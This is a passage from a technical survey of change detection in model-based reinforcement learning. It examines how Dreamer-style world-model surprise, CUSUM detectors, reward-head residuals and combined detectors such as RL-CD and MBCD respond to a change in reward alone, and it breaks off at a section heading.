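Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a change in observations or dynamics, which excludes a pure reward change. They also give practical reasons for not monitoring reward. An agent may have to take many actions between rewards, and even when rewards are frequent, a decline may take a long time to show. In a dangerous setting, it may then be too late to recover. They add that a fall in reward may point to the wrong cause.

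These are good reasons not to rely on reward alone. A robot about to walk off a ledge should stop when its movement forecasts fail, before it receives the bad reward. But an agent that already has a reward signal should still use it, and these reasons apply mainly to tests based on a decline in total reward. The reward residual can respond to the first reward that differs from the forecast. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) accepts that reward may be sparse or late, and monitors both signals because observation errors alone do not show how a change affects the task.

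### CUSUM on the dynamics loss

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, works with an agent that continues to learn. Its dynamics loss drifts even when the environment is stable, so a fixed threshold could mistake the agent's own learning for a change. Yang therefore compares each reading of L_dyn with the recent past. The detector takes one reading every 100 frames and expresses it as z_t, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a trailing window of 100 readings. It then updates

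S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds 8. The 0.5 is the slack, which keeps small fluctuations from adding up. (Here z_t is a standardised reading and not Dreamer's code.)

If the loss jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, each reading adds 2.5, and the total passes 8 at the fourth reading, after 400 frames. A rise of less than half a standard deviation does not build up. The window covers only about 10,000 frames, so a moderate rise has to trigger the alarm before the window fills with readings from after the change and the higher loss becomes the baseline.

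Yang tested the detector on a simulated two-legged walker. In three runs, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before the change. The runs all started from the same trained agent and had only 40,000 frames each before the change, so they provide little evidence about rare false alarms. A detector that averaged one false alarm every 100,000 frames would still have about a 30% chance of raising none in these runs.

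Yang also tried measuring surprise one step at a time on fresh transitions, which is closer to what Zollicoffer and colleagues do, and found that signal too weak and noisy. The two results are compatible because the KL bound did best on changes that were obvious in the image and worst on some changes to the body's mechanics, the kind Yang studied.

After an alarm, Yang's agent cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000 and keeps its networks as they are. Yang compared this with keeping the full buffer and with retraining the dynamics model and prediction heads from scratch. To make the comparison fair, Yang triggered the responses at the known time of the change rather than when the detector raised an alarm. The average returns (total reward per episode) were as follows.

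| Change | Frames after change | Full buffer | Reset model | Discard old replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old replay led to the fastest recovery. In the later period, the lead of discarding replay over resetting the model was within the variation between runs, and Yang counts the two as tied. When the detector was in control after gravity doubled, the agent still beat the full-buffer agent by about 203 in the later period. Yang did not report a run with the detector in control for the weaker motors.

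Discarding old data can also hurt performance. When gravity rose by only half, the agent with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid. Much of it also stays valid after a pure reward change, which makes the stored rewards out of date but leaves every stored movement correct.

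### Why neither detector responds to the price cut

Neither detector takes rewards as input. The KL bound uses only h, h₀, o and z, and Yang's test uses only the KL between posterior and prior. The code z_t is computed from h_t and the image, and h_t is computed from the previous code, action and recurrent state, so these values depend only on the episode's images, actions and random draws of the codes. Both detectors therefore decide whether to raise an alarm from a history without rewards, and the earlier proof applies to them.

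When the agent steps into exit A after the reward there has dropped from 4 to 1, it sees the same image as before, so the prior, the posterior and the KL are also unchanged. The reward head still predicts 4, which raises the term −ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) in the prediction loss, but neither detector uses that term. If the agent's weights and policy are frozen, as they were in Zollicoffer and colleagues' experiments, the drop in reward will not change how often either detector raises an alarm.

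Both methods aim to detect changes in dynamics or observations, so neither fails at its stated purpose here. But a user would be wrong to assume that nothing has changed just because neither method detects a change.

### What continued training could change

Yang's agent's weights are not frozen, and in standard Dreamer training reward errors also adjust the encoder and the recurrent network. After the price cut, these adjustments could change the codes for the cells near A. The prior would then have to learn to predict the new codes, and the KL could rise for a while even though the dynamics are the same.

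For the two-exit grid this effect is probably small. The codes already distinguish exit A from the other cells, so the reward head can learn the exit's new reward without changing them. The observation head also trains the codes to keep the information needed to reconstruct the image, and that information has not changed. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value errors or the image errors from shaping the latent state, and found that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on the image errors.

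The effect could be larger if the new reward depends on something that the codes leave out. Suppose the reward at A started to depend on a small mark on the wall that the encoder had learned to ignore. The reward head could not predict the reward until the encoder began to record the mark, and the prior would have to learn to predict the mark.

Dreamer variants differ in how much reward influences the codes. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) stops image errors from shaping the latent state. Its agent learns its codes by predicting rewards, values, episode endings and its own past actions, so a change in reward affects the KL more directly. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* uses a stop-gradient during pretraining to keep task rewards from shaping the world model at all. According to PyTorch, training the critic on replayed experience can also adjust the latent state in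 some implementations, which gives reward another way to influence it because the critic's targets contain rewards.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the KL in a Dreamer agent before and after a change in reward alone. The closest experiment, by Hafner and colleagues, kept its tasks fixed. A direct test would give two copies of a trained agent the same fixed policy, block reward and value errors from reaching the latent state in one copy, and change the reward function for both. With the policy fixed, a rise in the KL could not come from visits to unfamiliar cells.

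### The continuation head

Dreamer's remaining forecast, ĉ_t, is the probability that the episode continues after step t. The outcome c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The surprise is −ln of the probability the head assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose the head has learned that stepping into exit A ends the episode with 99% probability. An ending there gives a surprise of 0.01 nats. If A stops ending the episode, the next visit gives −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, even if the reward is still 4 and the image at A looks the same.

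The agent needs this forecast for planning because it multiplies all later imagined rewards by ĉ. With the old forecast, it would give almost no weight to rewards after A, so it would fail to plan the walk from A to B for another reward of 2, even though it forecasts both rewards correctly.

Like the reward, c_t is a training target and not an input to the encoder, so it does not enter the KL directly. If A no longer ends the episode, the KL may rise, because the agent receives images from beyond a point where its experience always stopped and the prior may predict them badly. If episodes start to end early at a cell in the middle of the grid, no further images arrive from which to compute a KL, and only the continuation head's error reveals the change at once.

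The continuation head can learn only from endings that the training data mark. Many implementations mark only true endings, such as a player's death, and not time-outs. In those agents, halving the time limit would not produce a continuation error.

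## How to measure reward surprise, and when it misleads

Dreamer already computes a signal that would reveal the price cut at exit A. This signal, the reward-head surprise, is −ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t), the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward head gave to the reward the agent then received. It is the reward term of the training loss, and both the KL bound and Yang's detector leave it out.

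Reward surprise can be high even when the reward function hasn't changed. The reward head may have been inaccurate all along, or it may have made its prediction from a wrong latent state. Some agents receive no reward after training, so they have nothing to compare with the predicted reward.

### The reward head's output

Suppose a reward head forecasts a normal distribution with mean r̂ and standard deviation σ. The surprise is then

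(r − r̂)² / (2σ²) + a constant,

so it depends only on the size of the reward residual. With σ = 1, the drop at A from 4 to 1 raises the surprise by 4.5 nats.

DreamerV3 has a different kind of output because it has to cope with rewards of any size without new settings. Hafner and colleagues give the head a fixed list of possible rewards, called bins, and the head assigns a probability to each. The bins lie at symexp(−20), …, symexp(20), where

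symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1).

This function is the inverse of symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which compresses large numbers. The bins are therefore close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, and the largest is about 485 million. The forecast r̂ is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

For a small example, suppose the numbers inside symexp go up in steps of 1. From zero upward, the bins are then 0, 1.72, 6.39, 19.1 and so on. A reward of 4 lies between 1.72 and 6.39. The two-hot encoding divides it between these two neighbours with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, since 0.51 × 1.72 + 0.49 × 6.39 ≈ 4, and gives every other bin a weight of zero. Training moves the head's probabilities p toward the weights w, and the surprise is

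−Σ w ln p, summed over the bins.

Suppose that many visits to A have brought the head's probabilities to about 0.51 and 0.49, with only 0.001 for the bin at 0. A reward of 4 then gives a surprise of 0.7 nats. After the price cut, the reward of 1 has a weight of 0.42 on the bin at 0 and 0.58 on the bin at 1.72, so

surprise = −(0.42 × ln 0.001 + 0.58 × ln 0.51) ≈ 3.3 nats.

The rise in surprise from 0.7 to 3.3 is the evidence of a change. The 0.7 occurs only because 4 falls between two bins, so a detector has to compare the surprise at that exit with its usual level there.

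The formula uses the bins' probabilities but not their values. If the head assigns a probability of 0.001 to every bin involved, a reward of 20 and a reward of 20,000 are equally surprising. The bins are also coarse for large rewards. If A's reward had dropped from 400 to 397, the residual would still be −3, but the surprise would rise by only about 0.05 nats. A detector should therefore also record the residual, which shows the size and direction of the change.

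### Reached states and imagined states

The reward head predicts reward from a latent state, which can come from the posterior or the prior. When the agent has just stepped into exit A, the posterior state encodes that it is there, so the residual is the difference between the reward the head learned for A and the reward A now gives. In an imagined rollout, the latent states come from the prior alone, and if the rollout has diverged from the agent's actual path, the head predicts the reward for the wrong location.

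Take a sequence of actions that the agent has both imagined and carried out, and compare the two at the same step. The imagined residual splits into two parts:

r − r̂(imagined) = [r − r̂(reached)] + [r̂(reached) − r̂(imagined)].

The first bracket is the posterior residual, which tests the reward function. The second bracket is the dynamics part, which contains two forecasts by the same head and no received reward. It is zero if the rollout ended in the state that was actually reached. The split is exact because r̂(reached) cancels when the brackets are added.

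Suppose the agent is three steps from A and moves left until it gets there. The table gives the residuals on the step when it enters A, for each of three changes.

| Change | Reward received | Forecast, reached state | Forecast, imagined state | Posterior residual | Dynamics part | Imagined residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1 instead of 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Ice doubles each step | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
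| Ice, and A pays nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

After A's reward is cut, the rollout still puts the agent in A on the third step, so the whole error comes from the reward function. On ice, the agent slides into A on the second step, when the rollout predicts it is still one cell away. The imagined residual is +4, although A's reward hasn't changed. If A also stops giving reward, the two parts of the error cancel, and the imagined residual is zero even though both the reward and transition rules have changed.

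### How large the dynamics part can be

The dynamics part can be large even when the environment hasn't changed. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five trained agents and let an outside policy play inside them. In DreamerV3's world model, the ball sometimes disappeared. Points in Pong depend on where the ball goes, so a reward forecast from a rollout that loses the ball can be badly wrong even if the reward head is accurate.

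Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy entirely inside each frozen model. The policy trained in DreamerV3's model scored −20.9 in the real game, where −21 means losing every point, compared with −5.5 for the original agent. Policies trained this way did worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games. These results come from one training run per agent. Lu and colleagues also inspected rollouts of 512 steps, while Dreamer imagines only 16 steps at a time during training, which leaves less time for errors to build up.

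The errors can also be biased in one direction. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, ran 50-step rollouts in Dreamer-type models of four simulated bodies. Rollouts that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift toward familiar parts of the latent space, even where the real body would have done something else. If those familiar parts have high rewards, the model overestimates the return. The imagined residual is then negative, as it is after a price cut, even though the environment hasn't changed.

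A rollout can also lose information that the reward depends on. In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a DreamerV3-based agent in a maze where it had to return to targets it had seen earlier. They measured how much more reward the reward head predicted around arrival than at other times. For targets out of view, this measure rose from 0.154 to 0.587 when they gave the reward head direct access to a running estimate of the target's position. For visible targets, it rose less, from 0.482 to 0.679. The policy had the same position estimate in both versions, so the weak predictions came from the reward head's input.

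Theory gives some idea of how the two parts grow. According to *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, the error of a forecast return can grow with the square of the planning horizon because of drift in the imagined states, while the reward model's own error adds up only linearly. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the total error in the return by

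ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn,

C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the worst one-step errors of the reward model and the dynamics model. L_r, L_f and L_π limit how fast the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change as their inputs change. With γ = 0.97, L_r = 1, L_f = 0.9 and a policy that ignores the state (L_π = 0), the bound multiplies the reward error by 33 and the dynamics error by 255. In the two-exit grid, the reward jumps from 0 to 4 within one cell, so L_r would be at least 4 and the dynamics multiplier at least four times as large. The bound covers the worst case and is usually loose. It held in all 525 of Timor and colleagues' numerical tests, but the median ratio of bound to actual error was about 65. It applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1.

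### Chance, and the case for imagined residuals

When the environment is random, even a perfect world model has large imagined residuals. Jiang (2024) gives a small example in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms. In one room, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The agent picks a direction at random. A rollout of the true model flips its own coin, so it puts the agent in the wrong room half the time and has an average squared reward error of 1/2. A false model with a single room where both directions give 1/2 is always off by 1/2, so its average squared error is 1/4.

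The false model looks better than the true one when judged by imagined residuals. The true model's posterior residual is always zero, because the agent has already seen which room it is in.

Imagined residuals are still useful for judging plans. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, proves that their average size bounds the error in a plan's estimated value when the environment is deterministic and the action sequence is chosen without looking at the state. This bound is tighter than one that also penalizes every wrong state, because a wrong state adds no error to the estimated value if its predicted reward is right.

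Talvitie illustrates this with a shooting game in which a bullseye earns 20. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a surrounding patch that is too small to include an approaching bullet, so it produces a garbled explosion that never occurs in the real game. The best reward to predict for this image is probably 20, since the target has been hit, but a reward model cannot learn that from any amount of real data. Talvitie therefore trains the reward model on the dynamics model's flawed states, paired with the rewards from the real game. Li and colleagues similarly train their reward head on 15-step rollouts of recorded actions.

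This kind of training makes the imagined residual less reliable for change detection, because the reward model learns to compensate for the errors of one particular dynamics model. If those errors change as the agent keeps learning, the compensation no longer fits, and the imagined residual can rise even when the environment hasn't changed. The posterior residual is therefore a better test of whether the reward function has changed.

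### Testing rewards without a world model

A detector can also work without predicting rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) tests the raw rewards of a trained agent with a fixed policy. The method first records the agent's rewards over many ordinary episodes of T steps each. Rewards within an episode depend on one another, and some steps are much noisier than others, so a standard test that assumes independent and identically distributed rewards can perform poorly.

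Greenberg and Mannor instead treat an episode as one point with T coordinates. From the recorded episodes they estimate its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of the reward at each step and the extent to which rewards at different steps vary together. For a new episode with rewards X, the statistic is

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where 1 is a column of T ones. This is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the test raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. If the steps are independent, the weight of each reward is one divided by its variance, so noisy steps count for little.

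Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a change lowers both average rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2 on average, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so its fall is 1.0 standard deviations. With normal noise and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on a single episode detects the change 7% of the time using the plain sum and 26% of the time using the weighted sum.

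When rewards are normally distributed and the change lowers them by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false alarm probability is more likely to detect it. Greenberg and Mannor also give a variant for changes that affect only part of an episode. It transforms the deviations from the usual rewards by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest 90% of the transformed values.

The threshold has to account for the fact that the detector runs many times. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will almost certainly raise one if it runs often enough. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by a bootstrap, which means resampling from the recorded data:

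1. Draw whole episodes at random from the record and string them together. This keeps the dependence between steps within each episode.
2. Run every test along this sequence, as the detector would, and note the most extreme result (the smallest p-value).
3. Repeat many times, and choose the threshold that only 5% of these unchanged sequences would cross.

In the main experiment, which used the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the 5% limit on false alarms applied to a whole run of 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each. That is about one false alarm per million steps if they are spread evenly. The measured false alarm rates were close to 5%.

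In HalfCheetah, the agent earns reward for speed and loses reward to a control cost that grows with the square of the force it uses. Greenberg and Mannor changed the gravity, the agent's mass and the control cost. Only the control-cost change is a pure reward change. The agent's policy is fixed, so it moves as before but receives less reward, and a model of observations alone could not have detected the change.

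The covariance-based tests detected the increase in control cost in all 100 runs, usually within a few episodes. When the cost rose by 30%, a window of the latest 5 episodes was enough to detect it quickly. When it rose by 10%, the detector needed its longer window of 50 episodes. A test on the average reward, a CUSUM test and Hotelling's test, a standard multivariate test, all had very poor detection rates for this kind of change. In a second environment, where the agent balances a pendulum, the average-reward test missed even a tripling of the control cost.

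Noise in the later part of HalfCheetah's episodes made the standard tests less effective. In some scenarios they detected more changes from the first 100 steps of one episode than from ten complete episodes. The weighted tests did not have this problem, but uneven weights can cause a different one. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum, the average reward fell while the rewards with the highest weights rose slightly, and the weighted tests did badly. Combining three tests, run side by side, gave at least reasonable results in every scenario.

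The method needs no model of the environment and no access to the agent's internals, so it is easy to add to an existing system. It used 10,000 recorded episodes of HalfCheetah, but about 300 gave reasonable results. Heavier gravity that slows the runner down also raises an alarm, so an alarm doesn't show whether the reward function or the dynamics changed. The method also needs a fixed policy, because it compares each reward with what the agent used to earn at that point in an episode. An agent that is still learning would set it off just by behaving differently. A posterior residual avoids both problems as long as the reward head is accurate, because it compares the reward with a forecast for the state the agent has reached. Greenberg and Mannor note that their test works on any signal that comes in episodes, so one could apply it to these residuals.

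### When the head never learned the reward

In many tasks nearly every reward is zero, so evidence of a change comes late, as it does when the agent seldom visits exit A. The reward head may also never learn to predict such sparse rewards.

In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found that DreamerV3's reward head missed most of the sparse rewards in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. They counted a reward as predicted if the forecast at that exact step was more than half of the true value. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time the player reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. The reward head had similar trouble with a robot arm at a desk, a robot hand that turns a block and a wheel loader that dumps rocks into a truck.

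Part of the explanation is timing. Suppose a block earns a reward of 1 when it first touches a bin, and the camera doesn't show the exact moment of contact. A forecast of 1 that comes one step early is wrong twice, once when it predicts a reward that doesn't arrive and once when it misses the real one, so its total squared error is 2. A forecast of 0 at every step has a total squared error of 1. A head trained on squared error therefore does better by predicting no reward than by predicting the reward at slightly the wrong time.

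The problem persisted with DreamerV3's two-hot loss, which is not a squared error. Lee and colleagues also tried bigger reward heads, which made almost no difference. Training on more sequences with sparse rewards helped, but less than their own method, reward smoothing, which spreads each reward over several neighbouring steps before training. With a window of nine steps, a reward of 300 becomes nine rewards of about 33, so a forecast that is one step off adds little to the loss. In Crafter, neither agent, with or without smoothing, ever reached three of the 22 achievements. The smoothed version had better prediction rates for 15 of the other 19.

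Better reward forecasts didn't always lead to a better agent. Smoothing improved performance in the three robot tasks, but in Crafter the versions that spread rewards both forward and backward in time did worse than plain DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward heads in these versions predicted too many rewards that never came. Such a head would also be a problem for a detector, because every false forecast gives a negative residual that looks like a cut in reward.

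A change in the environment can lower reward surprise. Suppose the head always forecasts 0 for a diamond. While each diamond gives a reward of 1, the residual is +1 and surprise is high, although nothing has changed. If the game then stops rewarding diamonds, the residual falls to 0 and the surprise disappears, because the forecast is now correct. A detector that looks only for rising errors would miss this change, but one that compares the residual with its past level could detect it if it also responds to a fall.

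Timing errors are easier to handle because they cancel when you sum the residuals over a short window. If the head forecasts a reward of 4 one step too early, the residuals are −4 and then +4, which sum to 0. If A has also cut its price to 1, the residuals are −4 and then +1, which sum to −3, so the real change is still visible. Summing doesn't help with rewards that the head misses altogether.

### Unfamiliar latent states

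Even at a state the agent has actually reached, the residual is evidence about the reward function only if the head has learned to predict reward for states like it. Suppose somebody repaints the walls around exit A. The encoder may produce a code that never occurred in training, and the head may predict a reward of 0.8 instead of 4. The agent still receives 4, so the residual is +3.2, and a detector could wrongly report that the reward has risen. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on Seaquest would be vulnerable to this kind of error, since their reward predictions depended mostly on the score display.

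Training several models and comparing their forecasts can reveal such cases. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, 2025) measures uncertainty by the variance among several world models' reward forecasts, and rewards the agent for exploring where that variance is high. A change detector could use the same variance to discount doubtful residuals. If the forecasts for a repainted exit are 0.8, 3.5 and 1.9, the models have not learned its reward, so a large residual there is weak evidence of a change. If they all forecast 4 and the agent receives 1, a change in reward is a much better explanation.

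Berger and colleagues' results suggest limiting this check to states the agent has reached. They measured disagreement between the models' predictions of the next latent state, not of reward, and found it a good guide to the uncertainty of a single step. Over long rollouts it became misleading, because the models' predictions grew more similar as the imagined path drifted into familiar states, even though that path was far from what the real body would have done.

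### Agents that receive no reward

Computing a reward residual requires an observed reward. During training, a simulator or a person can supply one, but a robot working in a warehouse may have no instrument that measures how well it is doing. It can still plan with the reward forecasts it learned, but it can't check them against actual rewards.

A monitored Markov decision process is a formal model of this situation. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent observes it. When the agent can't observe the reward, it receives the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable reward". In one example, the agent moves along a row of cells and can press a button to turn monitoring on, which reduces its reward. The best policy is to go straight to the rewarding cell with monitoring off. *Generalization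 in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that the agent's goal still includes the rewards it doesn't observe.

Receiving ⊥ differs from receiving a sparse reward. An agent that receives 0 learns that the step gave no reward, whereas ⊥ contains no information about the reward. Suppose the agent in the two-exit grid has monitoring off when A cuts its price. It receives ⊥ both before and after the cut, so no detector can find the change, just as if the agent monitored only its observations. Storing ⊥ as 0 would instead produce a residual of −4 on every visit to A, whether or not the price had changed.

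The agent can't use its own forecasts in place of the missing rewards, because the residual would then be r̂ − r̂ = 0 whatever reward A gives. An outside judge would be independent of the reward head but could be less accurate. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a general vision-language model was less accurate than the reward head built into a video world model for robots when both judged the same frames. Even a perfect judge of images would miss the price cut, because A looks the same as before.

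An agent that can switch monitoring on can choose when to pay to observe the reward. With the noise assumed earlier, detecting the price cut takes about 1.5 observed visits to A. An agent that observes the reward on one visit in ten would need about 15 visits, or roughly 307 steps at one visit every 20 steps. It pays for monitoring on only a tenth of its visits, but it keeps going to the wrong exit until the alarm goes off.

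Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets a minimax standard for these cases, under which the agent plans for the worst values the hidden rewards could have. Such an agent might avoid A if it could never observe A's reward, but it still couldn't detect a change in that reward.

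## Detectors that merge both errors into one score

Some detectors add reward and observation prediction errors into a single score, so that one alarm covers every kind of change. Whether the alarm would go off after the price cut at exit A depends on how the detector adds the errors. Some sums preserve all the evidence from the rewards, while in others ordinary observation noise hides it.

### A weighted score for each model

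da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, introduced RL-CD, short for reinforcement learning with context detection. A context is a period in which the rules stay the same. The agent keeps several partial models, one for each context it has met, and each model estimates both the dynamics and the reward function. After every step, RL-CD scores each model on how well it predicted the latest transition and reward. The best model becomes the current one and learns from the step. If no model scores above a minimum threshold, RL-CD adds a blank model and trains that instead, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how many contexts there are.

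The score is a weighted average of two qualities:

quality = Ω × q_R + (1 − Ω) × q_T.

q_R measures the accuracy of the reward forecast and q_T that of the transition forecast. Each ranges from +1 for a perfect forecast to −1 for the worst possible one. Da Silva and colleagues suggest Ω = 0.5 in general, but they used Ω = 0 in a task where the agent must catch a moving ball. At Ω = 0, rewards do not affect the score, so RL-CD cannot detect a change in rewards alone.

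They did not work out what happens after such a change at other values of Ω, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the current model predicts every transition perfectly (q_T = +1) and gets the reward as wrong as it can (q_R = −1). Then

quality = −Ω + (1 − Ω) = 1 − 2Ω.

At Ω = 0.5 the quality is 0. With the threshold of −0.1 used in the ball-catching task, RL-CD would therefore keep the model. It would add a new one only if Ω were above 0.55.

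A higher Ω causes the opposite problem. If the transitions are as wrong as possible and the rewards are right, the quality is 2Ω − 1, which is below −0.1 only if Ω is less than 0.45. So with this threshold, no single Ω lets the detector catch both kinds of change, and between 0.45 and 0.55 it misses either kind on its own. A threshold slightly above 0 would solve this at Ω = 0.5. But chance events also lower the quality of a correct model, so a higher threshold makes unnecessary new models more likely.

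In the two-exit grid, the reward prediction is wrong only on the step into A. If RL-CD averages its score over recent steps and the agent reaches A every 20 steps, 19 of every 20 steps score +1 and the other scores 1 − 2Ω. The average is 1 − Ω/10, which is still 0.9 when all the weight is on reward (Ω = 1).

The formula for q_R may weaken the reward's influence further. RL-CD learns by running averages, so after N visits to a state and action, the next visit changes the estimate by 1/(N + 1) of the error. RL-CD computes both qualities from these changes, and a normalising factor should scale each change back up to the full error. For the reward, the printed formula appears to leave the 1/(N + 1) in. In that case, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible penalty after nine visits would be 0.2 instead of 2, and q_R could not fall below 0.8. No choice of Ω would then lead to a new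 model. The mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in the program.

### Separate sums that became one

Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*, replaced RL-CD's quality score with CUSUM. Their aim was a detector with a firmer basis in statistics and fewer parameters to tune. Beynier (2018), in *Contributions to Multiagent Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Partial Observability*, describes three running sums for detecting a switch from context i to context j:

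V_T ← max(0, V_T + ln [T_j / T_i])

V_R ← max(0, V_R + ln [R_j / R_i])

V_TR ← max(0, V_TR + ln [T_j R_j / (T_i R_i)])

A context's model assigns probability T to the next state and probability R to the reward. Each sum has its own alarm threshold.

Beynier notes that V_T can detect a change in the dynamics alone and V_R a change in the reward function alone, which helps when only one changes or when they change at different times. The combined sum V_TR may detect a change faster when both change at once. The modified RL-CD uses only V_TR, so it does not test rewards and transitions separately.

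If context j differs from context i only in A's reward, the transition terms are zero and V_TR equals V_R, so the combined sum loses nothing.

The combined sum does worse when the alternative context has the wrong dynamics. Suppose the agent knows two contexts, one with a dry floor and a reward of 4 at A, and one with an icy floor and a reward of 1. The reward at A then drops to 1, but the floor stays dry. Each visit to A adds 4.5 nats on average in favour of the second context. If that context gives an ordinary one-cell step a probability of 0.1 and the first gives it 0.9, every such step subtracts 2.2 nats. A few steps cancel the evidence from a visit to A, so it cannot build up across visits. An unusually low reward might still trigger a detection, but the agent would then switch to a model that predicts ice. V_R changes only at A, so its evidence would persist between visits.

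### One Gaussian for next state and reward

MBCD, the detector by Alegre and colleagues, merges the two signals in one log-likelihood, which it computes from neural network predictions. It trains five networks for each context. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward and for every number in the next state. MBCD combines the five outputs into one normal distribution, whose variance also grows when the networks disagree. It treats the errors in different numbers as independent, so the log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each number. The state of the simulated runner HalfCheetah has 17 numbers, so the sum has 18 terms, one of which is for the reward.

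MBCD then runs a multivariate version of CUSUM, with one running sum for each known context. Each sum compares that context's model with the current model on the next state and reward together. If a sum passes the threshold, the agent switches to that context.

A context that the agent has never met has no model, so MBCD makes up a forecast to compare with the current one. This forecast has the current model's variances, but it misses the actual outcome by δ standard deviations in every number. Let e_i be the current model's error in number i, measured in standard deviations, and let d be how many numbers there are. The evidence for a new context at each step then simplifies to

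L_new = ½ (Σ e_i² − dδ²).

This test pools all the errors. With an accurate model and no change, Σ e_i² is about d on average. A change that shifts only the reward, by m standard deviations, adds m² to this. The sum therefore climbs only if

m² > d (δ² − 1).

Alegre and colleagues use δ = 2 for HalfCheetah, where d = 18 (17 observation numbers plus the reward), so the reward has to shift by more than 7.3 standard deviations. If the same test used the reward alone (d = 1), the threshold would be only 1.7 standard deviations. If the observation were a 64 by 64 colour image instead of 17 numbers, the threshold would be about 192.

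The paper cites John Healy's proof that the delay of multivariate CUSUM does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. The proof covers a shift in the mean of a normal distribution. When the test is designed for a specific shift, dimensions that don't change add nothing to the log-likelihood ratio, however many there are. The made-up forecast for a new context doesn't specify the direction of the shift, and the shift needed for detection grows with the square root of d.

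### Two tests with changed goals

Two of Alegre and colleagues' experiments include pure reward changes. In the first, the HalfCheetah robot must run at a target speed. Its reward is −|v − v_target| − 0.1‖a‖², where v is its forward speed and a is the list of forces it applies at its joints. The experimenters occasionally draw a new target between 1.5 and 2.5. The robot observes its own speed but not the target, so a new target changes only the reward.

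In the second experiment, a particle moves through a maze and observes only its own coordinates. Its reward is the negative of its distance to a hidden goal, plus a bonus of 1 near the goal. Moving the goal changes the reward almost everywhere without changing what the particle observes or how it moves.

MBCD handled both changes well. On HalfCheetah, the experimenters also reversed or disabled joints and added wind. The sums usually crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change, and when an earlier context returned, MBCD went back to the model and policy it had learned for that context. Alegre and colleagues write that MBCD detected all the changes in this run, although it modelled the windy context with the same networks as the default one because, they explain, the wind barely altered the dynamics. In the maze, MBCD's rewards stayed high and roughly constant as the walls or the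 goal moved, while two standard learning algorithms sometimes failed.

These reward changes are much easier to detect than the price cut at A. If HalfCheetah runs at 1.5 and the target rises from 1.5 to 2.5, it loses 1 unit of reward at every step. If the networks predict reward with a standard deviation of 0.1, this shift is 10 standard deviations, L_new averages 23 nats, and its sum passes HalfCheetah's threshold of 100 on the fifth step. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the shift is only 5 standard deviations and L_new averages −14.5, so the test for a new context would probably never raise an alarm, although a test on the reward alone would pass the same threshold after about ten steps.

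Alegre and colleagues did not test the state and reward errors separately, for example by running MBCD on only one of them. When only the target speed changes, the next-state forecasts remain valid, so an alarm within a few steps must come almost entirely from the reward. But the experiments do not show how often state errors delay or prevent the detection of a smaller reward change, or how much the reward helps detection when the dynamics change too.

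MBCD was also compared with two meta-learning methods, which train on many contexts beforehand to adapt quickly to new ones. Both assume a known reward function and were built only for changes in dynamics, so the comparison is little help in judging how well MBCD detects a change of goal.

### Reward as one more observation

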